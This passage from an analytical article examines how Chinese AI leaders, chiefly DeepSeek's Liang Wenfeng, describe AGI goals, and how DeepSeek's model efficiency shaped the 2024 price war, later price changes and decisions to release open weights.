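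The roadmap is more definite than the one he gave in 2024. He told Yu then that even people within DeepSeek disagreed on the route, and that the company had placed three bets: mathematics and code, natural language, and multimodality (handling images and sound as well as text). He thought AGI might take two, five or ten years but would arrive "in our lifetime".

Multimodality is no longer one of DeepSeek's main bets. In the version of the leaked transcript on the Chinese business site Huxiu, it is a component that DeepSeek will develop as needed. Graylin and colleagues report that DeepSeek is moving towards multimodality because the company considers it a prerequisite for AGI. Both could be true, since multimodality could be necessary for AGI without being the hardest part or the first to tackle. If the two accounts conflict, the transcript is better evidence of Liang's own view, because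 Graylin and colleagues do not name their source.

### A model that helps to build the next one

Liang told investors that DeepSeek's next model should first be useful to its own researchers, who can then build the one after it sooner, and that usefulness to the public was not the main goal. He admitted that this was an odd way to think about a product, but he believed it was the fastest route to AGI and that a model good for DeepSeek would probably be good for others too. That last assumption is reasonable for programming but weaker for patients or schoolchildren, whose needs have little in common with those of an AI researcher.

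The rule is based on the belief that AI can speed up AI research. An investor asked Liang whether his view that AGI would arrive gradually meant there was no critical point. He agreed there was none but said progress would be "non-linear".

AI development can keep accelerating without a single turning point. Suppose a company needs 12 months to build a model, and each model cuts the time needed for the next by 20%. The following four models take 9.6, 7.7, 6.1 and 4.9 months, so the company builds five models in about 40 months instead of 60. None of the five is a turning point, because each one helps by the same proportion.

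The result depends on research staying equally difficult. If each new model is 25% harder to build than the last, the effects cancel out (0.8 × 1.25 = 1) and every model takes 12 months. AI's help therefore has to grow faster than the difficulty of the research. It also has to address whatever is holding researchers back, and Liang told the same investors that DeepSeek's main constraint was compute. AI can help a company use its chips more efficiently, but it can't get suppliers to deliver more.

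The word "singularity" fits awkwardly with the denial of a critical point. Taken literally, the first version of the calculation does lead to a singularity, because it implies an endless series of models within 60 months, which is physically impossible. Liang probably used the word more loosely to mean the stage at which the cycle can run without people. That would be a milestone, but a company could approach it gradually, as AI takes over one part of the work after another.

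Yao also expects a gradual change and thinks it has begun. He told the AGI-Next panel that Claude had written 95% of the code for its own project. But writing code is only part of AI research, and the figure doesn't measure how much of the thinking people still did.

Yang made a similar prediction on 25 March 2026 at the Zhongguancun Forum, a technology conference in Beijing. He divided large-model training into three stages. Developers relied on existing data and human labels in 2023 and 2024, and in 2025 on tasks people had chosen because the answers could be checked. He expected AI research and development to speed up gradually from 2026, according to the Chinese financial news service Cailianshe. 新浪网's *月之暗面创始人杨植麟：AI研究进入AI主导阶段，大模型训练将迎来新阶段* (2026) says AI leads the research in the third stage.

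Lin was more sceptical. He told the panel that the technology had been developing linearly, and that even ChatGPT had looked that way to people who worked on such models. Outsiders see a leap because a small improvement in programming ability can suddenly be worth a lot of money. But Lin was describing past progress, while Liang was describing what might happen once models do more of the research themselves.

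### Liang's reasons

In 2023 Liang gave Yu a scientific motive for pursuing AGI. He wanted to test the conjecture that human thought is essentially a process in language, in which case human-like AI might emerge from language models. He said that because AGI was among the hardest things his team could attempt, they asked how to do it, not why. A year later he added a national motive, saying that China had benefited from decades of Western computing research without contributing much and that he wanted it to become a contributor. He also said that working on the hardest problems helps attract the best people.

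His reasons in 2026 were partly moral. He told investors that the founders had started DeepSeek out of goodwill towards the world, to make something useful to people. He was also sure that AGI would be enormously valuable. In Huxiu's text, he says AI might eventually account for 10% of the economy, and argues that any company trying to keep all of that for itself would fail because it would meet too much resistance.

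Feng (2026), in *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s surprising philosophy revealed in leak*, describes what Liang calls "restraint" as pursuing an ultimate goal instead of short-term gains. Liang claimed that holding back commercially raised DeepSeek's chances of achieving AGI. He compared the opportunities of 2025 and 2026 to sesame seeds and later ones to watermelons.

Liang puts AGI ahead of making as much money as possible now, but he also expects the AI age to produce many companies worth trillions, and DeepSeek to be one of them. Headlines such as The Standard's *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit* are therefore slightly misleading.

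### The goals of other leaders

Tang's idea of AGI starts from how people learn. He compared early language models to children who memorise books and only later learn to reason. He said at AGI-Next that today's models still lack several human abilities, which he used as a list of things to build.

One is what Tang called sensory integration, the way a person combines sight, sound and touch into a single perception. Another is memory, where he adds a fourth level to people's short-term, working and long-term memory: the written record that humanity keeps after individuals die. He would like models to have all four. The most speculative is self-awareness, which at first means that a model can explain what it is and why it produced a given answer. He acknowledged that experts disagree about whether this is possible, and said he was inclined to think it worth exploring.

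Like Liang, Tang puts robots near the end of the path to AGI. He expects sensory integration to let a model carry out long tasks on a phone or computer. Once it can do that, he said, AI will have an occupation like a human worker, and only then can it enter the physical world. He was more willing than Liang to predict when the next advance would come, and was "very confident" that a major new method would appear in 2026. Lin thought a breakthrough in memory would take at least another year.

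Yang talks about AGI as something without an end. In an interview with the journalist Zhang Xiaojun in early 2024, he compared Moonshot's work to walking towards unknown, snow-covered mountains. When they spoke again in the summer of 2025, he said the mountain might have no summit and that he hoped it never would. He had been reading *The Beginning of Infinity*, in which the physicist David Deutsch argues that every solved problem leads to new ones and that knowledge can grow without limit. At AGI-Next, Yang justified the pursuit by quoting a conversation with Kimi, Moonshot's model. He said that giving up on AGI out of fear would mean giving up the upper limit of human civilisation.

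Alibaba has the most expansive stated goal. At its annual cloud conference in Hangzhou on 24 September 2025, Eddie Wu said AGI was certain but only a starting point. He said the real aim was artificial superintelligence (ASI), which would surpass people and improve itself. He described three stages, in which AI learns from people, then assists them, then surpasses them. In his account, AGI would free people from most of their everyday work, and ASI would make discoveries in medicine, materials and energy.

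Wu and Liang agree that self-improvement comes after AI has learned to do human work. They disagree about the physical world. Wu thinks an AI needs raw data from it to surpass people, while Liang leaves it until the end. Wu also had a commercial interest, since Alibaba rents out computing power and customers will need more of it the further AI has to go. In the same speech, he said Alibaba would spend more than the 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) it had already promised for AI and cloud infrastructure over three years.

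Lin described Qwen's purpose differently four months later at AGI-Next. He talked about users in Pakistan who had asked for a model that understood Urdu, and about students who could not afford to run experiments on larger models. He said that anyone whose goal was not to help all of humanity might do better not to start. He wanted Qwen to become an agent that could operate a computer and eventually pour a cup of tea, but he described these as a series of useful abilities rather than a threshold.

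ByteDance's research division, Seed, says its mission is to find new approaches to general intelligence. In January 2025 it set up a programme called Seed Edge for long-term AGI research, with its own computing resources and more time before the company judges its results. AGI research is still one of ByteDance's many activities. MiniMax puts more emphasis on who will benefit. Its founder, Yan Junjie, told the World AI Conference in July 2025 that AGI would certainly be achieved and should serve everyone, without one organisation controlling it.

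### Leaders who put applications first

Robin Li, Baidu's founder, has been the best-known sceptic. At a technology fair in Paris in May 2024, he said AGI was still more than ten years away. Two months later, at the World AI Conference, he argued that models are worth nothing without applications and urged companies to stop competing over models. He made a similar argument in November 2025, when Baidu presented its Ernie 5.0 model, saying that a healthy AI industry would create most of its value in applications and that chip makers were taking too large a share. Baidu has nevertheless kept training its own large models, so Li objects to AGI as a business plan but not to developing better AI.

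Kai-Fu Lee founded 01.AI in 2023 to train large models, but in January 2025 he said it would leave the very largest ones to companies that could afford them. By March it was selling businesses software built on DeepSeek's models. Lee had concluded that 01.AI could not afford to pursue AGI, which did not require him to change his mind about whether AGI was possible.

Yao's position at Tencent falls in between. As a researcher, he is interested in self-learning, which he had been calling the most important part of superintelligence since 2022. But Tencent can use models long before they reach that level. Yao told the AGI-Next panel that most people, most of the time, do not need a very strong AI, and that many in China use chatbots as a better search engine. He thought Tencent could often help consumers more by giving a model additional context about them than by making it more intelligent.

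### "Smart enough to do human work"

After attending the July 2026 conference, Graylin and colleagues reported that Chinese labs define AGI instrumentally, as "smart enough to do human work", and do not imagine a conscious or godlike system. The labs regard AGI as one long-term goal among several. Graylin and colleagues suggest that this difference may cause misunderstandings with Americans who think of AGI as a single end point.

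The definition matches much of what the leaders say in public. Tang's milestone is an AI with an occupation, Wu's AGI takes over everyday work, and Liang wants a robot that does the housework. All three describe AGI by what it can do for people. OpenAI has defined it in a similar way, so the wording alone does not distinguish the two countries.

It fits less well with what they expect to happen afterwards. Their ambition is much larger than automating office work, even if neither man believes in a godlike machine. On Liang's staircase, a model that can do all human work can also do AI research, and it goes on to produce its own successors. He told one investor that AI would be able to go beyond what humans already know, and gave the example of AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, which in 2016 played a move that no human expert had expected. Wu was more direct and named superintelligence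 as the goal.

Tang, who founded one of the largest Chinese labs, is an exception to the other half of the finding. He said at AGI-Next that AI might one day have consciousness, and he included self-awareness among the abilities researchers should try to give it. The definition Graylin and colleagues heard in Shanghai may still be the usual one in Chinese labs.

AGI is one goal among several for Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance, which earn their money from other businesses. Liang, however, told investors that DeepSeek works only on the "main line" of AGI and that its products are by-products.

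Part of the disagreement may come from whom the visitors met. People at a trade conference talk about what customers can buy, and an engineer who adapts models for banks has no reason to bring up self-improving AI. Graylin and colleagues do not say who gave the definition or how many people did. Their finding helps correct the idea that everyone in Chinese AI is pursuing superintelligence, but it cannot show that the founders are not pursuing it.

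### How DeepSeek spends its time and money

Talk about AGI costs nothing, and it helps with recruiting and fundraising. DeepSeek's conduct is better evidence of how much its founder means it.

DeepSeek's treatment of consumers is the best-known example. Millions of people began using its chatbot around the Chinese New Year of 2025. According to Huxiu's text, Liang said the company tried to serve them well but did not try to keep them or make money from them, and had no wish to become the next ByteDance or Tencent. He said that at one point it hardly wanted to maintain the service, but the users would not leave. The Star's *DeepSeek focuses on AGI breakthroughs over quick profits* (2025) reached a similar conclusion that March, more than a year before Liang had outside investors to persuade. Tom's Hardware's *Deepseek 'clearly not interested' in scaling up* described a team of 160 people working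 on new models instead of commercial products.

DeepSeek's neglect of its chatbot is weaker evidence than it looks. Graylin and colleagues found that general chatbots earn very little in China, so DeepSeek gave up little income. Competing with ByteDance for users would also have been expensive, and a company of 160 people might well have lost.

DeepSeek's working practices suggest a research organisation. Liang told investors that employees should spend no more than half their time on formal projects. They can spend the rest on their own ideas, without performance targets and usually without overtime. In *The DeepSeek Thesis*, ChinaTalk notes that he defended this as necessary for good research, not as a kindness.

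His account matches what he had said on the record before. In 2024 he told Yu that any researcher could use the training cluster's chips without approval. He also said that one of DeepSeek's most important inventions, a way for a model to keep track of a long text with fewer computing resources, began as a young researcher's own idea. The company then formed a team that took several months to make it work. It is less certain that employees still have half their time free in 2026, given how many of them were labelling data.

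The 2026 funding round can support either reading. In 2023 Liang said venture capitalists were a poor match for DeepSeek because they wanted a quick return. Three years later he accepted outside money, but he also invested heavily himself, and *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026) reports that the arrangement secured his control. He told investors that keeping his team together was the one interest he would not compromise on, and that the money had greatly reduced the risk of losing people. This suggests that he raised money to protect the research.

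But Liang also promised investors more commercial activity than before. He spoke of earning a few hundred million dollars from business customers in 2026 and of a possible net profit soon after. When an investor asked whether DeepSeek resembled Bell Labs, AT&T's research laboratory, Liang said it did not, because Bell Labs had no need to make money and DeepSeek does. The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly prioritizes AGI research over quick profits despite billions in funding* adds that the company was developing DeepSeek Code, a possible competitor to Anthropic's Claude Code. Businesses will pay for a coding agent, but it is also the tool most likely to help DeepSeek's researchers build their next model, so developing one is consistent with prioritizing either profit or AGI research.

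Video generation is a clearer test because the two motives would lead to different decisions. Liang told investors that DeepSeek would not make video or 3D generators, since they had little to do with the main line of intelligence. Yet Graylin and colleagues found that video is the only AI service Chinese consumers and businesses reliably pay for, so a company that mainly wanted revenue would have good reason to offer it.

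## The 2024 price war and low pricing since

Liang says that DeepSeek charges less than it could. This is easier to check than his statements about AGI because DeepSeek's price lists are public. Developers charge for access to their models by the *token*, a short piece of text such as a word or part of a word. They usually charge more for the tokens the model writes (output) than for those the customer sends (input). In May 2024, a low price from DeepSeek set off a round of price cuts. Within about two weeks, China's largest technology companies had cut the price of some models by as much as 97% or made them free.

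### May 2024

DeepSeek released its V2 model on 6 May, charging 1 yuan (about 14 US cents) per million input tokens and 2 yuan per million output tokens. Baidu was then charging 120 yuan per million output tokens for a version of its top model, according to KrASIA's *LLM prices hit rock bottom in China*. Five more companies on this list responded by 22 May. The Tencent figures are from Zheng (2024), *Tencent, iFlytek Join China's LLM Price War*, and the rest are from KrASIA.

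| Date | Model | Price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 6 May | DeepSeek-V2 | 1 yuan for input, 2 yuan for output |
| 11 May | Zhipu GLM-3-Turbo | From 5 yuan to 1 yuan |
| 15 May | ByteDance Doubao | 0.8 yuan |
| 21 May | Alibaba Qwen-Long | From 20 yuan to 0.5 yuan |
| 21 May | Baidu Ernie Speed and Ernie Lite | Free |
| 22 May | Tencent Hunyuan-Lite | Free |
| 22 May | Tencent Hunyuan-Standard | Input cut by almost 88%, output by 50% |
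| 22 May | Tencent Hunyuan-Pro | Cut by 70% |

Baidu made its announcement four hours after Alibaba. But the companies mostly made their lighter models free and kept charging for stronger ones. The speech-technology company iFlytek, which joined the price war on the same day as Tencent, made its Spark Lite model free but charged 21 yuan per million tokens for its best model.

Some advertised discounts were also less impressive than they sounded. China Daily reported ByteDance's announcement that Doubao would cost business users 99.3% less than the industry average. Comparing Doubao's 0.8 yuan with Baidu's 120 yuan gives the same figure, but Baidu's price was at the top of the range rather than typical.

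### Liang's account

Two months later Liang told Waves that the reaction had been "very surprising", in ChinaTalk's translation, and that he had not expected other companies to be so sensitive about price. He said DeepSeek had worked out its costs and added a small profit, because it wanted neither to subsidise customers nor to make exorbitant profits.

Liang also corrected the usual account of who followed DeepSeek's price cut. He said Zhipu had cut the price of an entry-level product while its models comparable to V2 stayed expensive. ByteDance, he said, was the first to match DeepSeek's price with a flagship model, which led the other large companies to follow. Liang believed their models cost much more to run than his. He had never expected anyone to match his price at a loss, but the competition came to follow what he called the "subsidy-burning logic" of the internet era.

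The "small" profit may have been larger than the word suggests. KrASIA put High-Flyer's gross margin at over 70% when its servers were fully busy. The real margin was probably lower, because gross margin counts only the direct cost of providing the service and few providers can keep every server busy all day. Even so, DeepSeek seems to have had room to charge less.

Liang's claim that the others sold at a loss is doubtful for ByteDance. Unnamed sources told Jiemian News that Doubao had a positive gross margin after the cuts, and that a later version, Doubao-1.5 Pro, had a gross margin of 50%. Tan Dai, who runs ByteDance's cloud business, Volcano Engine, has said that it never wanted growth without gross margin. He told Cheng, in *Volcano Engine bets better models, not lower prices*, that prices fell in 2024 because "models were only worth that much at the time". ByteDance has an interest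 in denying that it sold at a loss, but Liang had no access to its accounts.

### How DeepSeek made V2 cheap to run

V2 needed less computation and memory per token than a conventional model of its size, which the Waves article attributes to two changes to the Transformer architecture.

One is a *mixture of experts*, which saves computation. In each layer of an ordinary Transformer, every token goes through the same large block of calculations. In most layers, DeepSeek replaced this block with many smaller ones, called experts. For each token, a component called a router scores the experts, picks the few with the highest scores and combines their results. If the experts held 200 billion parameters and the router picked one in 20, each token would use only 10 billion of them.

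V2 had 236 billion parameters in total. The provider still has to keep all the experts in memory, since the next token may need any of them. The design therefore suits a company with enough customers to keep all the experts in use.

The other change, *multi-head latent attention*, saves memory. A model writes one token at a time, and each new token depends on the whole conversation so far. To avoid repeating calculations, the model stores some numbers for every earlier token. An ordinary Transformer stores a separate set for each of its attention heads, which process different relationships in the text, so a long conversation takes up a lot of memory. DeepSeek's model stores one compressed set per token in each layer, from which the numbers for every head can be recovered. According to Waves, this takes 5% to 13% of the usual memory.

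The saving lowers the price because it lets a chip serve more conversations at once. A chip with room for the stored numbers of 10 conversations in the ordinary design has room for about 77 to 200 in DeepSeek's. The chip has to read the model's parameters from memory at each step, and more conversations can share each read. The cost per token falls by a smaller factor, because the calculations for each conversation still take time.

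Liang later described low prices as a by-product of this research. In Wu's translation of the leaked investor meeting, he said low cost was "first a result" and that efficient computation let DeepSeek train a larger model on the chips it had. That fits what he insisted in 2024, that DeepSeek worked on new designs because its goal was AGI.

### Why large companies could follow, and who refused

A cloud company can lose money on a model and still gain from the customer, because a business that connects its software to the model may well need the servers, storage and databases the company also rents out. KrASIA compared the models to a storefront. For example, a provider loses 500,000 yuan if a customer pays 1 million yuan for tokens that cost 1.5 million to produce, but it earns 1 million if the same customer also rents 5 million yuan of servers at a 20% margin.

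The large companies were already used to price wars. Fortune (2024) noted that Alibaba, Tencent and JD were fighting a separate one over ordinary cloud services, and that deep discounts are common in China.

Start-ups had no cloud business to make up for their losses, as Fu Sheng, the chief executive of the app developer Cheetah Mobile, pointed out at the time. He said they would have to find other business models. Kai-Fu Lee refused to join the price war. His company, 01.AI, kept its Yi-Large model at 20 yuan per million tokens, and he told reporters that price wars result in losses for everyone. Within eight months 01.AI had given up training the largest models, perhaps because of the price war.

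Zhang Junlin, a research head at the social media company Sina Weibo, said the others' models had become so similar that any company that did not match a price cut risked falling behind. He predicted that the price war would eliminate some developers.

*LLM price war sees cream rise to top* (Cheng, 2024) reports that other founders were more positive at an AI conference in Beijing that June. Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, hoped that cheap models would become infrastructure like water and electricity. Wang Xiaochuan, of the model developer Baichuan, expected fewer resources to be wasted, because companies that had trained models only out of fear of falling behind would become users instead. Li Dahai of the start-up ModelBest thought the price war was partly marketing.

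Moonshot's Yang Zhilin said that AI did perhaps 1% of the work in a typical business process, and that companies could avoid a price war once AI did more of the work than people. At the time, Moonshot was testing tips from users as a source of income.

### The ten-month rule

In May 2026 Liang gave investors a more exact pricing rule than "a small profit". He said DeepSeek sets its API prices so that equipment bought on the open market pays for itself in about ten months, which he considered a reasonable return.

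If equipment that costs 100 million yuan recovers its cost in ten months, it brings in 10 million yuan a month. If income stays the same, it brings in 360 million yuan over three years, or 3.6 times its cost, and 600 million yuan, or six times its cost, if it lasts five.

The real return would be much lower, because income is unlikely to stay the same. If falling prices halve the equipment's income each year, it brings in 120 million yuan in the first year, then 60, 30, 15 and 7.5 million. The five-year total is 232.5 million, or 2.3 times the cost. Idle chips also reduce income. If the equipment is only half as busy as DeepSeek assumed, it takes 20 months to pay for itself.

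The rule may or may not cover electricity, buildings and maintenance, because, as Wu points out, Liang did not specify whether he was counting revenue or profit. He also did not mention the cost of training the model, failed experiments, researchers' pay or the free chatbot, so a company could follow the rule exactly and still lose money.

The newsletter writer Linas found support for the rule in DeepSeek's earlier figures. ChinaTalk recounts that in early 2025 DeepSeek published an analysis in which R1 brought in $562,027 on an average day, at a profit margin of 545% on cost. Revenue was therefore about 6.5 times the daily cost of about $87,000, which is close to the rule's ratio of six times the equipment's cost over five years.

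But the match holds only if the equipment lasts five years and income doesn't fall. Linas also calls the 545% figure theoretical. Because DeepSeek had made the figure public, anyone inventing a transcript could have chosen a rule to fit it.

### Does demand respond to price?

Liang told investors that DeepSeek would charge more if it wanted to maximise profit, because customers used almost as many tokens when the price doubled. If a company sells 100 million yuan of tokens and loses only 5% of its volume after doubling the price, its sales rise to 190 million yuan. If it instead cuts the price to a quarter, customers have to use four times as many tokens to keep sales at 100 million yuan.

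DeepSeek nevertheless made such a cut. Liang said he had upset his team by setting one model's price fairly high, for fear of too much demand, and that everyone was happy after he lowered it to a quarter of that. He did not name the model, but it was almost certainly V4-Pro. According to the software company Apidog, V4-Pro cost $3.48 per million output tokens at launch in April 2026 and $0.87 after a 75% cut in May.

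The two remarks don't fit together well, because a high price cannot prevent excess demand if demand hardly depends on price. Liang may have meant that existing customers do not react to moderate price changes, while a very low price attracts new ones. Tan said in June 2026 that Volcano Engine's customers were using 180 trillion tokens a day, more than 1,500 times as many as two years earlier. Lower prices surely contributed to this growth, but the models also became much more useful, and the total doesn't show how much each contributed.

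### Prices from late 2024 to late 2026

The price war continued after May 2024 and spread to other products. That December, ByteDance began selling a model that understands images for 3 yuan per million tokens, as The Star's *TikTok parent ByteDance intensifies China AI rivalry with 85% price cut* (2024) reported. In February 2025, after new low-priced releases from DeepSeek and ByteDance, Baidu announced that its Ernie chatbot would become free. Nine months earlier, it had been charging 59.90 yuan a month for the best version. Fortune (2025) reported that Baidu attributed the change to the falling cost of running its models.

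Chinese companies raised prices early in 2026, then cut them from late May, according to Global Times' *Global AI token prices plunge as technology improves* (2026). ByteDance and Tencent cut prices after DeepSeek did so for V4-Pro. Analysts quoted in Jiang's *AI for less* (2026) thought companies were rushing to claim market share and expected prices to fall further.

An industry insider told the state-run Global Times that DeepSeek's price was approaching the cost of the electricity used to produce the tokens. If so, the price would have left almost nothing to pay for the equipment, and Liang's ten-month rule could not have held. The insider may have meant the rate for *cached input* (text the model has already processed for an earlier request), which was 0.025 yuan per million tokens, far below the ordinary price.

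DeepSeek soon changed direction. On 29 June it told customers it would double its prices during Beijing office hours, from 9:00 to 12:00 and from 14:00 to 18:00, to distribute resources better and make the service more stable (Jiang, 2026, *DeepSeek bucks China's AI price war with peak-hour surcharges for API services*). It did not set a starting date at first (Zieminski, *DeepSeek V4 pricing, verified*). In August it announced a much larger increase, with off-peak prices at half the new peak rate.

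| Output price per million tokens | V4-Pro | V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Launch, April 2026 | $3.48 | $0.28 |
| After the May cut | $0.87 | $0.28 |
| From 16 August, peak | $3.96 | $1.32 |
| From 16 August, off-peak | $1.98 | $0.66 |

*DeepSeek increases prices for AI services by multiple times* (Rai, 2026) reports the August prices, which largely reversed the May cut for V4-Pro. V4-Flash, the cheaper model, had kept its launch price until then, and its peak price is now almost five times as high. The price of cached input rose even more steeply for V4-Pro. DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* lists it at $0.022 per million tokens off-peak, about six times the rate after the May cut. This increase matters most to people who run agents, because an agent repeatedly sends the same instructions and files to the model.

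The increase fits Liang's view that customers barely react to price, and a shortage of chips would also explain it. But DeepSeek wanted customers to move their work to quieter hours, which assumes that price affects at least when they use a model. If the peak hours are still the ones announced in June, it is mainly users in China who pay the higher rate, while an office in New York or San Francisco working from nine to five pays the off-peak price all day.

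Other Chinese companies were also charging more for their best models. Tan's interviewer mentioned that Zhipu had raised its GLM prices three times because demand exceeded supply. Tan said better models can command higher prices because they create more value for customers. He starts from that value, whereas Liang says he starts from the provider's costs. Tan thinks a customer will switch only if the benefit is at least two or three times the cost of switching, and that a provider should set its price accordingly. Yang had expected something similar in 2024, when he linked the end of the price war to AI doing more of the work.

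Chinese regulators had by then begun to act against what officials call "involution", intense competition that exhausts everyone involved. In September 2026 Shu Wei, a vice minister at the State Administration for Market Regulation, promised cost investigations and price inspections of companies that compete through malicious low prices, according to Global Times' *China's top market regulator to curb 'involution-style' competition* (2026). *China Sets Cost Rules to Curb Industrial Price Wars* (Yu, 2026) reported that the regulator and the state planning agency also published a method for deciding whether manufacturers were illegally selling below cost. Neither measure is specific to AI models.

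A rule against selling AI below cost would be hard to apply because the result depends on which costs count. DeepSeek's prices are probably well above the cost of chips and electricity, but many developers might be selling below cost if research and training are included.

That summer, OpenAI said it would cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% and GPT-5.6 Terra by 20%, and Anthropic dropped a planned price increase for Sonnet 5. *China’s AI catch-up is forcing Silicon Valley to cut prices* (Liu, 2026) attributes these changes to Chinese competition, which is plausible because they came so soon after Kimi K3. But competition is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since running costs were falling for everyone and DeepSeek more than doubled its own prices in the same month.

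The price gap between top models remains large. According to Rai, Anthropic charges $50 per million output tokens for Fable 5, about 13 times V4-Pro's peak price. Before V4-Pro's price increase in August, Fable 5 cost 57 times as much.

### Whom the price war was aimed at

The May 2024 price cuts look like competition among Chinese companies. Alibaba undercut ByteDance by 0.3 yuan six days after Doubao went on sale, and Baidu responded to Alibaba the same afternoon. Liu Weiguang, then head of Alibaba's public cloud business, said the purpose was to speed up the use of AI in the domestic market. Liang told Waves that DeepSeek was not mainly trying to win users from anyone and did not much care that ByteDance had followed, because selling cloud services was not its main goal.

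Cheng's report on the June conference opens with the claim that the price war would help China close the gap with the United States. None of the founders quoted in it mentions the United States; they talk about customers, waste and who will survive.

By May 2026 Liang was describing low prices as a Chinese advantage in international competition. He told investors that OpenAI had at first thought it could monopolise the world, but that it might face a challenge from China because Chinese people were "willing to take less". As a general rule, he said, those who take more will lose to those who take less. He expected China to become the largest producer of AI, with the most chip capacity and electricity, and to make it more cheaply than anyone else, as it does in other industries.

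This does not show that he had OpenAI in mind when he priced V2. He was speaking two years later, to investors who wanted to know how a Chinese company could compete with richer American ones. His account from 2024 is closer to the event and fits what the other companies did.

### Can China win on cost?

Some costs are lower in China than in the US. Ngai and Leung (2026), in *China isn’t trying to beat the U.S. at AI*, put the average pay of a Chinese AI engineer at about $57,000 a year, far below American levels. They add that some provinces halve the price of electricity for data centres that use Chinese chips.

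They also describe a weaker reason for low prices. Chinese businesses are reluctant to pay for software and often build their own, so the domestic software market is only about a quarter the size of America's. Jun Xu, an investor they interviewed, argues that AI companies can earn no more than the value of the office work they replace, which is lower in China because salaries are lower. Whatever their views on AGI, Chinese developers therefore have a commercial reason to look for customers abroad and undercut American companies there.

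Liang's prediction is harder to reconcile with his own pricing, because a company whose equipment pays for itself in ten months is not obviously accepting less profit. DeepSeek seems to have undercut others mainly because its models cost less to run, and it publishes the designs that made this possible, so competitors can study them. Liang expects the advantage to last because American labs have never had to economise. They may start if customers begin to leave, although OpenAI's price cuts alone do not show that its costs have fallen.

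Liang's claim that customers hardly notice a doubling of the price is a further difficulty, because a cheaper competitor would then struggle to attract them. His rule is also difficult to test, because he may have been talking about attitudes more than prices. He said that nobody had taken the money yet and that a company could lose merely by setting out to take more.

The August price increase showed that low pricing has a practical limit, because even the world's cheapest producer needs enough chips to meet demand. Liang expected the shortage of Chinese chips to last about three more years, but thought it might be over within five.

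Even if he is right, the producers may not earn much from it. According to The Low Down, he told investors that three or four serious competitors would remain in China, that prices were already low enough for a price war, and that nobody would make windfall profits. Wu thinks the larger profits could go to companies that use cheap Chinese models in their own products and charge for finished work, such as a settled insurance claim.

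## Why they release model weights, and when they do not

DeepSeek charges little for its models and also lets anyone download them for free, so a competitor with enough chips can sell the same models. Liang has given two explanations for releasing the weights, two years apart. Leaders at Alibaba and Moonshot give other reasons, and ByteDance keeps its main models closed.

### Liang's two arguments

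In 2024, Waves asked Liang what would protect DeepSeek if it published its inventions. He replied that keeping a disruptive technology closed protects a company only temporarily, and that even OpenAI's secrecy had not stopped others from catching up. He said DeepSeek's lasting advantage was its team, which gained know-how as it worked. In ChinaTalk's translation, he called open source "more of a cultural behavior than a commercial one", explaining that researchers enjoy seeing others build on their work and that a company earns respect by contributing. He promised that DeepSeek would not switch to closed models, because he thought a strong technical ecosystem mattered more.

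The average delay of seven months that Epoch AI found supports Liang's point about catching up. But seven months is a long time to have the best product, and customers pay extra for that. In the same interview, Liang said that copying takes time and money even when a technology has no secrets, and gave Nvidia's chips as an example. Publishing a model shortens that time for competitors, so he must believe that the respect, the recruits and the ecosystem are worth more to DeepSeek than a longer head start.

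The argument would fail if DeepSeek's people left, because a competitor that hired them would gain the expertise it could not get by downloading the weights. Liang seems to recognize this, since he told investors in 2026 that losing the team was probably the company's biggest risk.

In that meeting he also argued, in Wu's translation, that open source has no effect on DeepSeek's business model, because running a large model is hard and running it cheaply is much harder. He said he hoped others would deploy DeepSeek's models and was not worried about competing with them. DeepSeek was very willing to help its competitors, he said, naming Alibaba, Zhipu and Moonshot, since it lost nothing by doing so. He also denied that DeepSeek publishes an inferior version and keeps a better one for itself.

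DeepSeek has published its models since R1 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell them. A company that runs R1 on its own servers therefore pays DeepSeek nothing. As ChinaTalk points out, DeepSeek's business income must come from customers who use its API. Many Chinese companies and government bodies connected DeepSeek's models to their internal systems in early 2025. Some of the companies apparently became lasting customers, so for them the free model worked as an advertisement.

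As Wu notes, we can't know what DeepSeek would have earned with closed models, so nobody can prove that openness costs it no revenue. DeepSeek loses a sale whenever a company that would have paid for the API installs the model itself. The more it helps others deploy its models, the less it can rely on the difficulty of deployment to protect those sales.

DeepSeek's low prices probably protect it better. If it charges only a little more than its costs, another company selling the same model has little room to undercut it. Liang would be wrong if large cloud companies regularly sold DeepSeek's models for less than DeepSeek does and took its customers.

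### Students, phone makers and cloud customers

Lin told the AGI-Next audience that Qwen's open releases had come about partly by chance. His team used a small model with 1.8 billion parameters for cheap internal experiments, and a junior colleague suggested publishing it. Lin didn't see why, since in 2023 the model was almost unusable. In ChinaTalk's translation, the colleague said it would help students graduate on time if they lacked the compute for a model with 7 billion parameters. Phone makers later asked for a size in between, so the team made models of 3 to 4 billion parameters.

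Users also found faults. When Qwen's image model removed a person from a picture, the rest of the picture shifted slightly, which is a serious problem for anyone who edits photographs professionally. Lin said his team would never have thought of this problem without the open-source community. The team fixed it in a later version.

The students explain why Alibaba published small models, but not why it later published much larger ones. Zhou Jingren, the chief technology officer of Alibaba Cloud, gave broader reasons on Chinese state television in January 2026. According to the translation in Geopolitechs' *A CCTV conversation*, he said that only a few companies can afford the computing power for advanced AI, so a handful of technology giants might end up controlling it, and that Alibaba wanted more people to take part. He added that open models let businesses experiment cheaply, and he saw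 a growing chance for Chinese models to help shape technical standards. By his count, developers had built about 180,000 models from Qwen.

Alibaba also has a simpler commercial reason to release weights. On the same programme, its vice president Zhang Liang described a platform where customers rent computing power from Alibaba to run open models. A free model can attract customers to the cloud business, much as cheap models did in the 2024 price war. This commercial motive fits Alibaba's conduct better than Zhou's worry about concentration, which would be a reason to publish the strongest models too.

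### Reach and trust abroad

Start-ups such as Moonshot have no large cloud business to promote, but they need publicity. According to the newsletter Interconnected, Moonshot's first Kimi model was closed and attracted so little interest that the company decided to publish the weights of later ones. Almost nobody in the United States knew of Moonshot until programmers found that its open models were good and cheap.

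Graylin and colleagues found that demand from abroad has become the main source of growth for Chinese labs. But many foreign companies do not want to send confidential data to a Chinese company. Open weights let them run the model on their own computers or use it through an American provider.

Some Chinese customers value the same control. Qian Dongqi, chairman of the robot vacuum maker Ecovacs, told the television programme that he chose Qwen partly because his company could modify it and run it locally. Wang Qian, whose start-up develops models for robots, said the company could not have integrated a closed model deeply enough with its own models.

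Fortune (2026) reported in July that several American companies were using Kimi:

- Cursor, which makes programming software, used it to help build its coding agent, Composer 2.
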